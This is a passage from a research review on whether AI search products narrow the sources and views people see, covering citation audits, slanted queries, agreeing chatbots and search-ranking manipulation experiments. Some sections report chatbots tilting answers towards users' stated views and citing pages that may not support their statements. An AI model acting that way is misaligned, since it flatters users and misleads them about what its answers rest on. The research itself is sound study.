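Grossman and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of link counts because they collected all their data within two days. AI Overviews averaged 9.2 sources, Gemini 9.7 and Google's first page 8.8. The Jaccard overlap between the pages in AI Overviews and those in ordinary results averaged 0.18, which for lists of that length means roughly three shared pages out of nine. Overlap was higher (0.24) for debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, and lowest (0.08) for shopping keywords.

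An AI Overview appears on the same screen as the ordinary results, which most of these comparisons don't account for. Someone who sees both lists gets links to about 15 different pages instead of 9. So an AI Overview increases the number of sources Google shows, even though people opened fewer of them in the click experiments. Chatbot users get only the links in the chatbot's answer.

Audits differ on how many of the sources in AI Overviews are missing from the top search results. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that nearly 30% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% were missing from the top ten. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews on health questions cited 44% of Google's top five results. They collected no results below fifth place,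 so they can't tell whether the other pages cited ranked sixth or far beyond the first page.

Chen and colleagues found the least overlap. They gave AI systems requests such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones" and compared the domains in the answers with those in Google's top ten. The average Jaccard overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini, 12.6% for Claude and 15.2% for Perplexity. For more than half of the queries, GPT-4o shared no domain with Google. These numbers partly reflect the different lengths of the lists. The 1,000 queries also came from 100 templates applied to ten product types, so they were less varied than 1,000 separately written queries would be.

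Low overlap shows only that the sources changed, but Chen and colleagues also compared the types of sources. On 300 consumer electronics queries, social and community sites such as Reddit made up 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. Independent media and review sites made up 41% of Google's and 65% of Claude's. A shopper who used Claude would have seen more professional reviews and almost no links to ordinary owners' complaints. If professional reviewers and owners tend to notice different faults, the shopper would see a narrower range of views, which counting domains would not detect.

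Similarly, for news, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT was more likely than the search engines to cite the news agencies Reuters and AP, while the search engines favoured outlets such as CNN and USA Today. When a chatbot cites the agency instead of several outlets that reprint its story, the reader misses only copies of the same story.

### Link counts depend on product decisions

Zhang and colleagues found an average of 4.3 links per AI answer and 10.3 per results page. The difference suggests narrowing, but the AI average combines products that differ widely in how often they cite websites. In their data, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website.

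Grok cited far more sources in a later study. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions, about half in English and half in Chinese, to ten AI search products in March 2026. Grok cited sources in every answer and averaged 52 citations. The questions were different from those in the earlier audit, but they are unlikely to account for a change of that size.

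Three audits from 2026 give average links per answer for some of the same products:

| Product | Allaham and Diakopoulos | Liu and colleagues, March | Tannenbaum, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 12.6 | 17.8 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Copilot | 8.4 | – | 4.5 |
| Google's AI answers | – | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | – | – |
| Grok | – | 52.2 | – |

Perplexity averaged ten sources in two separate audits, which looks more like a setting than a judgment about how many sources each question needs. The gap Kirsten and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o, only one of which had to search, also suggests that the number of sources depends on how the system is set up.

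If someone measures Copilot in June 2026 and finds that AI answers cite half as many sources as a results page, the finding may not hold for other AI products or at other times. ChatGPT users got about four times as many links as Copilot's users did in the same snapshot. A company can also change the number of links overnight without making its model any better or worse at choosing sources.

An AI tool can show each user few sources at a time without confining its users as a group to a few sites. Across all the questions, Tannenbaum found an effective number of domains (N₂) of 61 for ChatGPT, 48 for Perplexity, 44 for Copilot and 43 for Google. Copilot gave fewer than half as many links as Google but spread them over slightly more domains, because it rarely cited the same site twice. The 15 questions all concerned one kind of business software, so this ranking could easily change with other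 subjects.

The same data show how much the collective range depends on people using different products. For the ten questions Tannenbaum could compare across all four products, the answers together cited about 43 pages per question, while the product with the most links cited about 19. If everyone switched to one chatbot, even the one with the most links, the group would lose more than half of those pages.

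### Concentration over many questions

An assistant could give ten links in every answer and still send people to the same few sites. To test for this, researchers pool the links from many answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The Gini index was 0.68 for the pooled citations, and for individual products it ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT.

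Citations look less concentrated in the rest of Allaham and Diakopoulos's data. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of citations, and 59% of the domains appeared only once. Wikipedia, the most cited, received less than 4%. They didn't run the queries through an ordinary search engine, so we can't use their figures to determine whether AI answers are more concentrated than the search results they replace.

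Zhang and colleagues found a lower Gini index for every AI product than for Google or Bing, though the difference was statistically clear for only three of the six. The AI products' shorter lists of links may partly explain this result. A product that gives few links will cite many of its domains only once, and the Gini index is zero when every domain has one citation. Zhang and colleagues suspect this helps explain the low scores for Gemini and Grok.

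Their most quoted result has a similar problem. Of all the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers, 38% appeared in both kinds of search, and the remaining quarter appeared only in ordinary results. But the study pooled six AI products, which at 4.3 links each give about 26 links per query, compared with about 21 from Google and Bing combined, so the AI products had more chances to turn up an unusual domain. Together they reached sites that the first pages of Google and Bing didn't, but a person who uses only one chatbot gets a small part of that variety.

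Of the products Liu and colleagues tested, some Chinese ones concentrated their citations on the fewest sites, but Chinese products varied widely. The top 20 domains supplied 71% of citations in Baidu's Wenxin but only 21% in DeepSeek. One reason for the concentration is that some products often cite their own company's sites. Baidu-owned domains made up 24% of Wenxin's citations, almost 14 times their share in the other products. ByteDance's Doubao took 26% of its citations from ByteDance sites, also about 14 times their share in other products, and Tencent's Yuanbao took 14% from Tencent sites.

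Liu and colleagues had no results pages for comparison, so Baidu's ordinary search might favour Baidu just as heavily. Grossman and colleagues made this comparison for Google and found that AI Overviews and Gemini were significantly more likely than its ordinary results to use Google-owned content. If this is true of other companies too, AI answers could increase a search company's influence over what people read without reducing the number of links.

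The products also differ in the language of the sources they cite. Although Liu and colleagues used a roughly even mix of English and Chinese questions, 96% of the domains that Alibaba's Qwen cited had Chinese titles, and 76% of those that ChatGPT cited had English ones. Across all pairs of products, the lists of the 20 most-cited domains had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.20. This is far higher than the 0.007 that Tannenbaum found, because Liu and colleagues compared the most-cited domains over the whole set of questions, while Tannenbaum compared the exact pages cited for the same question. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), which also compares pooled lists of domains, warns against using such lists to explain how similar the answers to individual queries are.

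### Pages that a model reads but doesn't cite

These audits all count links, but a model may use pages it doesn't link to. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, taken from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same question. LMArena's records include search logs, which the paper uses to calculate an "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages in the log minus the number of pages cited.

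The typical answer from Perplexity's Sonar models had ten pages in its log, five of them uncited. For Google's Gemini models, the typical answer had four pages in its log and cited none, and 92% of answers had no clickable citation. OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to cite everything they read, since the typical answer had two pages in its log and cited two. Strauss and colleagues doubt that they did, because about 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited weren't in its log, which suggests that OpenAI's logs left out some of what the model had read.

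They also compared how different models handled the same question, and found that models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each extra page visited. Such a large difference is further evidence that the number of links depends on how companies design their products.

For Sonar, then, counting links may miss half of the sources behind an answer. The uncited pages may widen the range of sources an answer draws on, but they don't help readers check the answer or discover new sites. Strauss and colleagues assumed that every page in the log was relevant, but some may not have influenced the text. They also studied answers that LMArena obtained through the companies' programming interfaces, which may treat citations differently from the public apps. Allaham and Diakopoulos, who used the chatbots' own websites, found about seven links per answer in Gemini.

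A model may also use fewer sources than it links to. Agnoli and colleagues tested whether the pages cited in medical AI Overviews supported the statements beside them. They estimate that the pages supported about 57% of the statements they could check, plus or minus roughly 12 percentage points. On criteria written by doctors, AI Overviews without citations scored about the same for accuracy and completeness as those with citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that Google's model may write the answer first and then look for matching sources. If so, an AI Overview with nine links might draw very little on any of those pages.

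The sources a model uses don't influence its answer equally. According to *User First Intelligence*, Huang and colleagues found that Wikipedia influenced the text of AI answers more than its share of citations would suggest, while social media influenced AI Overviews less. An answer that cites one encyclopedia article and three forum threads could therefore be mostly a summary of the encyclopedia article.

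Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited no sources for 18% of the medical questions they classed as high risk, where people most need to check the answer, and for 6% of those they classed as low risk. Many of the questions were longer than ordinary searches. Among the shorter ones, missing citations were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

### Credibility and political leaning are separate matters

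Several audits report range, credibility and political leaning together, which makes it easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets and other publishers, and merged its medium and low categories into "low", so a publisher with a mediocre record counts the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories. The ratings covered only about a fifth of the domains.

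Zhang and colleagues used ratings from the same website, and their results show that one heavily cited site can strongly affect a product's average credibility score. Bing scored best, largely because 28% of its rated citations went to bing.com, which has a good rating, though few readers would consider links to its own site a sign of better sources. Gemini scored worst, mainly because 41% of its rated citations went to Wikipedia, which has a slightly below-average rating. Most of the other AI products fell between Google and Bing.

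The medical audit used a more direct method, in which Agnoli and colleagues checked the pages themselves for features such as a qualified author, a date and a statement of who paid for the content. AI Overviews did worse than Google's top five results on four of six criteria, but the differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. AI Overviews cited commercial health sites such as WebMD more often, and academic hospitals and government health services less often. In contrast, Agnoli and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues' audit of non-medical queries found AI Overviews' sources more credible than ordinary results. The answer may depend on the subject.

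Political leaning is even harder to connect with range. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources than ordinary results and more centrist and right-leaning ones. Zhang and colleagues found that every product they studied, including Google and Bing, cited sources that leaned left on average. The two results don't conflict, because one set of sources can be further right than another and still lean left.

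Neither average measures how many political positions the reader encounters. An answer that cites one centrist newspaper could average zero, and so could one that cites a socialist magazine and a conservative one. Zhang and colleagues call Grok the least neutral product because only 16% of its answers averaged exactly zero, but an answer with sources from across the spectrum would rarely average exactly zero.

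An AI answer can also be one-sided when its sources aren't. Grossman and colleagues found that 33% of AI Overviews took a stance on political and other sensitive queries, compared with 6% of Gemini's answers. Both come from Google and cited similar numbers of sources, so the number of links is evidently a poor guide to whether an answer will be one-sided.

### A comparison that would settle it

The audits disagree partly because they use different baselines. If an AI Overview cites Google's sixth to tenth results, all five sources look new compared with the top five results, but none do compared with the top ten. Neither baseline matches what people used to read, which in Agarwal and Sen's experiment was usually one page at most.

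The timing of an audit matters almost as much. Kirsten and colleagues found an 18% overlap between AI Overviews collected two months apart, which is about the same as the overlap Grossman and colleagues found between AI Overviews and ordinary results collected at the same time. Two audits done a few months apart could therefore disagree even if both were done perfectly. There is also no agreed way to count citations in an AI Overview. *User First Intelligence* reports that two companies that sell citation data define citations differently, and that the gap between their counts changes over time.

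A better study would hold these things constant:

1. Draw a random sample of real searches and chatbot questions, and report factual, shopping and disputed questions separately.
2. Put each question to several AI products and search engines on the same day, ten times each, through the websites that people actually use. Repeat the whole exercise every three months.
3. Save the top 100 ordinary results, so that other researchers can choose their own cut-off.
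4. Compare the full lists first, then compare equal numbers of links from each product.
5. Calculate the effective number of sources for single answers and for equal-sized groups of users, and count pages that carry the same report as one source.
6. Rank the sites on both Cisco's list and Tranco.
7. Hide the AI answer from a random group of volunteers and record what they open, to establish what people would otherwise have read.
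8. Obtain search logs from the companies, including pages that the model read but didn't cite.

The fourth step would separate two explanations that current audits mix together. If AI answers have fewer sources overall but are as varied as the results page when compared at equal numbers of links, the product is showing too few links, and its developer could fix that by changing a setting. If the answers are still less varied at equal numbers of links, the problem is how the system chooses its sources, and adding more links would mostly add similar sources.

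## Does the narrowing start with the user's question?

Audits give every system the same queries, but real users write their own, and their wording depends partly on what they already think. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them may type "caffeine health risks" and get a page of risks. This query is directional, meaning it favours one side. It can be a form of selective exposure, the habit of preferring information that agrees with one's view and avoiding information that doesn't.

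The person might have typed the same one-sided question into a search engine, in which case the AI answer didn't cause the one-sidedness. AI answers narrow what people consult in this way only if people ask a chatbot more one-sided questions than they ask a search engine, or if the chatbot answers the same one-sided question more narrowly than a search engine does.

### How beliefs get into search terms

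Leung and Urminsky use the term "narrow search effect" for the way slanted searches help keep people's beliefs unchanged. They saw a first hint of it in American searches after the 2020 election. The higher a state's Republican vote share, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" compared with the same phrases about Biden (a correlation of 0.53).

State averages don't show what individuals do, so the researchers asked 768 people to rate their beliefs on six topics and write a search term they would use to learn more about each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term from 1 to 7. Between 9% and 34% of the terms on each topic were directional. People's beliefs predicted the direction of their terms on all six topics, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. Another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they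 were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34.

These are weak relationships. A correlation of 0.13 means that beliefs account for less than 2% of the variation in direction, and one of 0.34 means about 12%. Most people simply typed something neutral. Real searches look similar: of the 73 caffeine-related terms that people typed into Google at least 1,000 times a month, 26% were directional. (That is a share of terms, not of searches, so a hugely popular neutral term counts the same as a rarer slanted one.)

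Few people seem to do this on purpose. In the food and drink study, only 8% said they had picked their search term to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 after excluding them. People may not know or admit their motives. But a directional query can also be sensible, as when someone with a heart condition searches for the risks of caffeine.

### What a one-sided query does to beliefs

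To test whether the wording of a query matters, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 participants to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and then asked what they believed. In a similar experiment, 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 to one of the same queries.

The last two columns of the table give the gap between the two groups' beliefs afterwards, in standard deviations.

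| Topic | Directional terms, when people wrote their own | Correlation with beliefs | Gap after Google | Gap after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | unclear |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

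(The paper gives 0.1 for caffeine on ChatGPT, which is too small to fit the strong statistical significance it reports.)

The search results, rather than the wording of the assigned query, changed people's beliefs. When 251 people saw the same balanced results page but thought it came from different searches about caffeine, their beliefs didn't differ.

ChatGPT's answers shifted beliefs even though they included points from the other side. The answer about caffeine's benefits, for example, also included a warning that too much could cause insomnia and muscle tremors. A brief caveat after a list of benefits evidently doesn't have the same effect as a balanced answer.

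But ChatGPT didn't consistently produce a larger gap in beliefs than Google did with the same slanted query. The gap was much smaller for nuclear energy, larger for crime and about the same for petrol prices. The comparison is rough, because different people took part and the ChatGPT group read a ready-made answer instead of running a search. Still, it gives no reason to think that a one-sided question had a greater effect with chatbots of that generation than with Google.

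People also didn't seem to notice when their results were one-sided. In another study, 674 participants wrote their own query about a food or drink, and the search engine secretly replaced it with either "health benefits" or "health risks". Those who got benefits rated the food healthier afterwards, by 4.30 to 3.62 on a seven-point scale, yet both groups found the results equally useful and relevant. (The paper reports this as a gap of 1.97 standard deviations, but its other statistics imply about 0.35.)

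The effect can also extend to behaviour. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

These experiments measure what happens when everyone's query is slanted, but most people's own queries aren't. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people to write a search term about caffeine, then had half search with their own term and the rest with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people who started one point apart in their beliefs would typically end up 0.64 points apart after searching in their own words and 0.55 after the shared search. The direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. People stayed apart mostly because they held on to their starting beliefs, whatever they searched for. So the narrow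 search effect is small for the average person looking up caffeine, though it could be large for the minority who type a slanted query.

### A search box compared with a chatbot

Chatting may make people's questions more one-sided, which would be more troubling for AI search. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* with 115 Americans and three topics: universal health care, student debt relief, and federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement.

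Participants stated their position on one topic, made at least three queries, and wrote an essay of 50 to 100 words. The researchers randomly gave 40 of them a search engine that listed articles, 38 a GPT-4 chatbot, and 37 the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three tools drew on the same 47 documents per topic, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

The researchers then calculated a confirmatory query score for each person:

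score = (queries that favour the person's own view − queries that favour the opposite view) / all queries

Suppose an opponent of nuclear power asks four questions: what the dangers are, why it costs so much, what its benefits are, and how a reactor works. The first two questions favour the person's view, the third favours the opposite view and the fourth is neutral, so the score is (2 − 1)/4, or 25%. A score of 0 can mean that someone asked equally about both sides or asked only neutral questions.

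The average score was 1.5% with the search engine, 15% with the plain chatbot and 16% with the chatbot that gave links. The difference between either chatbot and the search engine was statistically significant, but it is smaller than it sounds. Chatbot users asked about 3.5 questions each, so a score of 15% amounts to about one extra question in favour of the asker's own side for every two users.

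Most queries were neutral. Sharma and colleagues report that 20% of queries favoured the participant's view and 5% opposed it. They present these as overall figures, but the 15-point difference matches that of the plain chatbot group and is too high for all three groups combined.

The extra one-sided questions had little visible effect on what people concluded. Average attitudes hardly changed in any group, and the sentences in the essays, scored the same way as the queries, averaged about 35% in all three groups. Adding links to the chatbot's answers had no measurable effect either, and people clicked an average of only 0.43 links per session.

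The groups did differ in how they judged new articles. After the search, participants read two, one on each side, and rated how much they agreed with each on a five-point scale. Search-engine users rated the like-minded article 0.8 points higher than the opposing one, and chatbot users rated it 1.8 to 1.9 points higher. The chatbot with links also increased the gap in how much people trusted the two articles. This is a worrying sign of polarisation, but it is hard to reconcile with the unchanged attitudes and essays.

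### Chatbots that agree or disagree with the user

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the chatbot an opinion. They removed the documents that argued for one side and instructed the model to favour the other, so that it either agreed or disagreed with the participant. They recruited 148 new people for these versions and compared them with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 213, but its account of the participants gives 223.)

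| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Disagreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory query score | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Same score for sentences in the essay | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Shift towards the person's original view, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Users of the agreeing chatbot asked far more one-sided questions, which is the clearest result in either experiment. They didn't rate their chatbot as significantly more biased than users of the neutral one rated theirs, but people did notice bias in the disagreeing version. The differences in essays and attitudes between the agreeing and neutral versions were only borderline.

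People who used the disagreeing chatbot asked roughly as many one-sided questions as those who used the neutral one. The disagreeing chatbot's users wrote more even-handed essays, though this difference was also borderline. They may have picked up opposing arguments without looking for them.

These results make it harder to say that the narrowing starts with the user, because each answer can influence the next question. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" before asking for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which sounds like accepting an offer from the chatbot. If so, the chatbot had partly chosen the question. The confirmatory query score covers a whole session, so it can't separate the slant a person brought to the conversation from the slant they picked up during it.

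### Other explanations for the gap

In the first experiment, chatbot users typed into a different interface from search users and read prose instead of a list. The search engine also matched words by how they sounded, while the chatbot matched passages by meaning. That kind of search engine encourages short keyword queries such as "sanctuary cities funding", which leave no room for the opinions a full sentence can express. Sharma and colleagues noticed that chatbot users' queries were longer and more expressive, so some of the gap may reflect how people phrased their questions rather than what they wanted to find out.

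The score also leaves out which links people opened, a choice only search engine users had to make. They clicked an average of 4.5 links to articles on their own side and 3.3 to articles on the other. So they did favour their own views, but after the results appeared. This may help explain why their essays were just as one-sided as everyone else's.

Each group had only forty people, and all three topics were American policy issues. The minimum of three queries probably affected the results too. Search engine users averaged 3.15 queries, which suggests that most stopped once they met the minimum. Without it, many might have made only one query, and the extra queries may have been more neutral or more varied than usual. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current assistants search and answer differently.

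### Do people ask chatbots narrower questions in everyday use?

A longer experiment found a similar pattern, though it measured a different kind of narrowness. In *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), people kept a diary while learning about nutrition for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google without AI Overviews. Participants began with a narrow question in 33% of the ChatGPT group's diary entries (32 of 98) and 4% of the Google group's (5 of 140). They described casually looking around in 9% of ChatGPT entries and 44% of Google entries.

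"Narrow" here means specific or personal, not one-sided. A ChatGPT user might ask how much protein someone of their own height and weight needs, whereas a Google user would look up the general recommendation. The personal question may be the better one, but it gives the user less reason to learn more about the topic. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished the study, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating their diary counts as precise measurements. Liao also worked on the 2024 experiments, so this evidence doesn't come from an entirely separate team.

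In two cases from the diaries, the user's wording didn't cause the narrowing. One participant asked ChatGPT a general question about nutrients but got a personal guide, because it had saved their details from the day before. Another complained that it assumed everyone eats meat.

A blank chat box might also narrow what people ask for, even on uncontroversial topics, because they have to guess what is available, and the results then reflect their guesses. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on finding live events, compared a chatbot, a set of filters, and the two together. People who had only the chatbot took longer and were less satisfied with the results, while those who had both did about as well as those who had only the filters, which show people what is available. Someone who has never heard of small modular reactors won't ask a chatbot about them, but might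 notice them in a list of headlines.

Records of real conversations suggest that most people don't argue with chatbots about politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Of users' political messages, 65% asked for information or an explanation and 9% gave an opinion or argument. Users stated a position in 8% of political conversations in the largest collection, 11% in another, and 28% in a third, which consisted of conversations people had chosen to share publicly.

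These figures probably understate how often questions are one-sided, because a question can favour a side without stating an opinion. For example, "What are the dangers of nuclear power?" is one-sided, but Zu would count it as a request for information.

Research on health conversations comes closer to measuring this directly. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) looked for leading questions in about 11,000 real conversations. A leading question asks whether a particular drug will work for a condition, instead of asking which drug would be best. Leading questions made up about 23% of messages that asked about treatment, and appeared in about a third of the conversations where users asked about treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions, and both judged the treatment inappropriate in 18 cases.

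Many leading questions are harmless, such as asking about a drug that a doctor has just prescribed. They also often followed an earlier question about treatment, so the chatbot may have suggested some of the drugs. The 23% is close to the 26% of common caffeine searches that were directional. The definitions and topics differ too much for a proper comparison, but we see no sign here that people's questions become much more slanted when they move from search to a chatbot.

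In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) had 937 US adults question GPT-4o about topics such as immigration, vaccines and highway repairs. Participants wrote in much the same style whether or not the topic was controversial. Most asked plain questions, and only about 7% ever requested references. But Xue and colleagues didn't record which side the questions favoured. They also told people to prepare for a discussion with neighbours, and the instructions for at least one topic mentioned pros and cons, which may have encouraged balance.

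On this evidence, people's own wording is a modest source of one-sidedness, and it was one before chatbots existed. Chatting may plausibly add to it, but the direct evidence is one small experiment where the difference was about half a question per person. The finding about chatbots that agree with users is stronger, and it matters more for developers because they can control how readily an assistant takes the user's side.

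An experiment could separate the effect of the interface from that of the answers by giving everyone the same AI answers and varying only whether they type into a search box or a chat window. Researchers would score each person's opening question separately from later ones. If chat users' opening questions were already more one-sided, the interface would be responsible. If the difference appeared only later, the answers would be the more likely cause.

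### When the assistant rewrites the question

The search engine may no longer receive the user's own words. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the assistant writes one or more queries of its own and refines them. The paper draws on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

An AI assistant can remove the slant from a user's question by rewriting it before searching. Leung and Urminsky found that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", and "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction". But it didn't do this consistently, and slanted caffeine queries still shifted people's beliefs. An assistant could also add a slant by searching only for evidence that supports the user's assumption. Researchers therefore need to record both the user's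 question and the assistant's queries, or they may attribute bias in one to the other.

Even with balanced sources, a model can follow the user's slant when it writes the answer. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini with artificial prompts from opposing sides, and found that its response to the user's slant depended on the topic and the side. Its answers moved towards the views of users who favoured more immigration but stayed close to neutral with those who wanted restrictions. They also moved towards the views of pro-Ukrainian users, mostly when the prompts came from a fixed template, but leaned against those of pro-Russian users. On AI adoption, the answers followed the views of both enthusiasts and sceptics.

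Equally slanted questions can get agreement for one user and a neutral answer or pushback for another. If a study used immigration questions slanted toward only one side, whether it found that the assistant echoes its users could depend on which side the researchers picked.

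## How far does one answer or ranking move opinion?

In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, one-sided search results changed people's beliefs about caffeine and nuclear energy. Older research, mostly about elections, reports effects that sound much larger. In a 2015 paper, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson described what they called the search engine manipulation effect, in which undecided people tend to move towards the side that the top results favour. Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023) for a US Senate subcommittee. An AI answer appears above the list of results or replaces it, so a slanted answer might have at least as much influence.

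### The same pages in a different order

Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters, and all five followed the same steps:

1. People read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for.
2. They had up to 15 minutes to do research on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looked like Google and gave 30 real results over five pages.
3. At random, some people got a ranking that put pages favouring one candidate first, and others got one that favoured a rival. Except in India, a third group got a ranking that favoured neither candidate.
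4. Everyone answered the same questions again.

In one experiment, every participant could open all 30 web pages, but most spent most of their time on the first page of results. The order of the results therefore largely determined what they read and narrowed the range of views they saw.

The first three experiments were about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Each had 102 participants in San Diego, hardly any of whom had heard of the candidates. The fourth was about the same election and had 2,100 American participants online. The fifth took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 voters who hadn't yet cast their ballots.

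From the second experiment on, Epstein and Robertson disguised the slant by moving one opposing page up to third or fourth place. In the US online experiment, 91% of people in the slanted groups showed no sign of noticing the slant, and in India 99.5% showed none. These figures are probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because they asked people only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them.

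### Why a 37% effect moved 19% of people

The main measure in this research is vote manipulation power, or VMP. If x people in the slanted groups chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ chose that candidate afterwards, then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

VMP is the percentage growth in a candidate's supporters, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. If support among 100 people rises from 10 to 15, VMP is 50% and the candidate's share rises by 5 points. If support rises from 50 to 75, VMP is again 50%, but the share rises by 25 points. The change in share is VMP multiplied by the starting share, so in a two-way race that starts level, the change is half of VMP.

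The published counts allow both calculations:

| Experiment | People in slanted groups | Chose favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Rise in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22 points |
| San Diego 2 | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28 points |
| San Diego 3 | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16 points |
| US online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19 points |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 points |

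A 19-point rise after about five minutes of searching is still a large effect. VMP also has a legitimate use, because it gives the lead that such a rise would produce in a tied two-way race. A candidate who gains 19 points takes them from the rival and so leads by about 37, the number that someone trying to rig an election would want. Epstein and Robertson defend the measure on these grounds.

The result from India, the only one from a live election, is much smaller. The paper also gives a higher VMP for India, 19.8%, which leaves out 56 people who moved against the ranking. The counts imply that these 56 switched away from the favoured candidate, while 133 people switched to that candidate. Epstein and Robertson argue that a company with detailed profiles wouldn't send slanted rankings to people who would react against them. But the company would have to identify those people in advance,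 whereas the researchers identified them afterwards.

The often-quoted 80% figure comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. The paper also reports a VMP of 73% for unemployed men from the Indian state of Kerala and −12% for conservative women in India. Researchers who look at enough small groups will find some extreme results by chance. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticises the claims based on the 20% and 80% figures, which many newspapers had repeated.

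The confusion also appears in later research papers. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from the same research programme, describes the 2015 study as showing that slanted results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", but the net shift was 19% of voters in the US online experiment and under 4% in India.

### A slanted answer box

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to an AI Overview in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. They put a short answer in a box above Kadoodle's results, again with Gillard and Abbott as the candidates. One version began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", then criticised Abbott and linked to a web page.

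In the first experiment, the results below the box favoured the same candidate as the box. In the second, pages for and against each candidate alternated.

| | Slanted results, no box | Slanted results and box | Balanced results, no box | Balanced results, slanted box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 213 | 58 | 119 |
| VMP | 44.1% | 48.7% | – | 38.6% |
| Results opened | 4.25 | 3.35 | 4.00 | 3.45 |
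| Search time (seconds) | 254 | 240 | 228 | 246 |

Adding a slanted box to already slanted results made no clear difference to votes, although people opened about a fifth fewer results. In the second experiment, a slanted box above balanced results produced a VMP of 38.6%, or about 19 percentage points if support started evenly split. People shown this box also opened fewer results than those without a box, but the difference could be due to chance. This experiment had fewer than half as many people as the first, so a drop of a fifth could easily have gone undetected.

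These experiments are an early attempt to measure both people's opinions and the sources they consult. They suggest that a slanted answer can change what people choose even when they then open three or four pages from a balanced list. In everyday searches, people usually open one page at most, and they open fewer when an AI Overview appears, so they have less chance to find the other side.

But people's ratings of how much they liked and trusted the candidates barely favoured the one in the box, and the researchers didn't count the differences as significant. Perhaps people who had no preference but had to choose followed the only recommendation they had. The box was also blunter than most AI answers, which seldom state which candidate is better.

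A third experiment replaced the search engine with a simulated voice assistant. The 1,138 participants chose from a list of ten questions about two Australian politicians, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Someone who asked about relations with the United States heard that one candidate wanted to strengthen them and the other wanted more trade with Russia and China. Half the people in the slanted groups heard the same reply with the names swapped.

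One such answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, four produced 59.5%, and six produced 65.8%. The share of people who reported noticing the slant rose from 5% after one answer to 41% after six. The shifts are unsurprising, because an American who has read two short biographies and then learns one relevant fact has good reason to use it. The experiment measures how far people's opinions shift when they have very little evidence. It had no search engine group, so it can't show whether a list of links would have shifted them less.

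### Does noticing the slant protect people?

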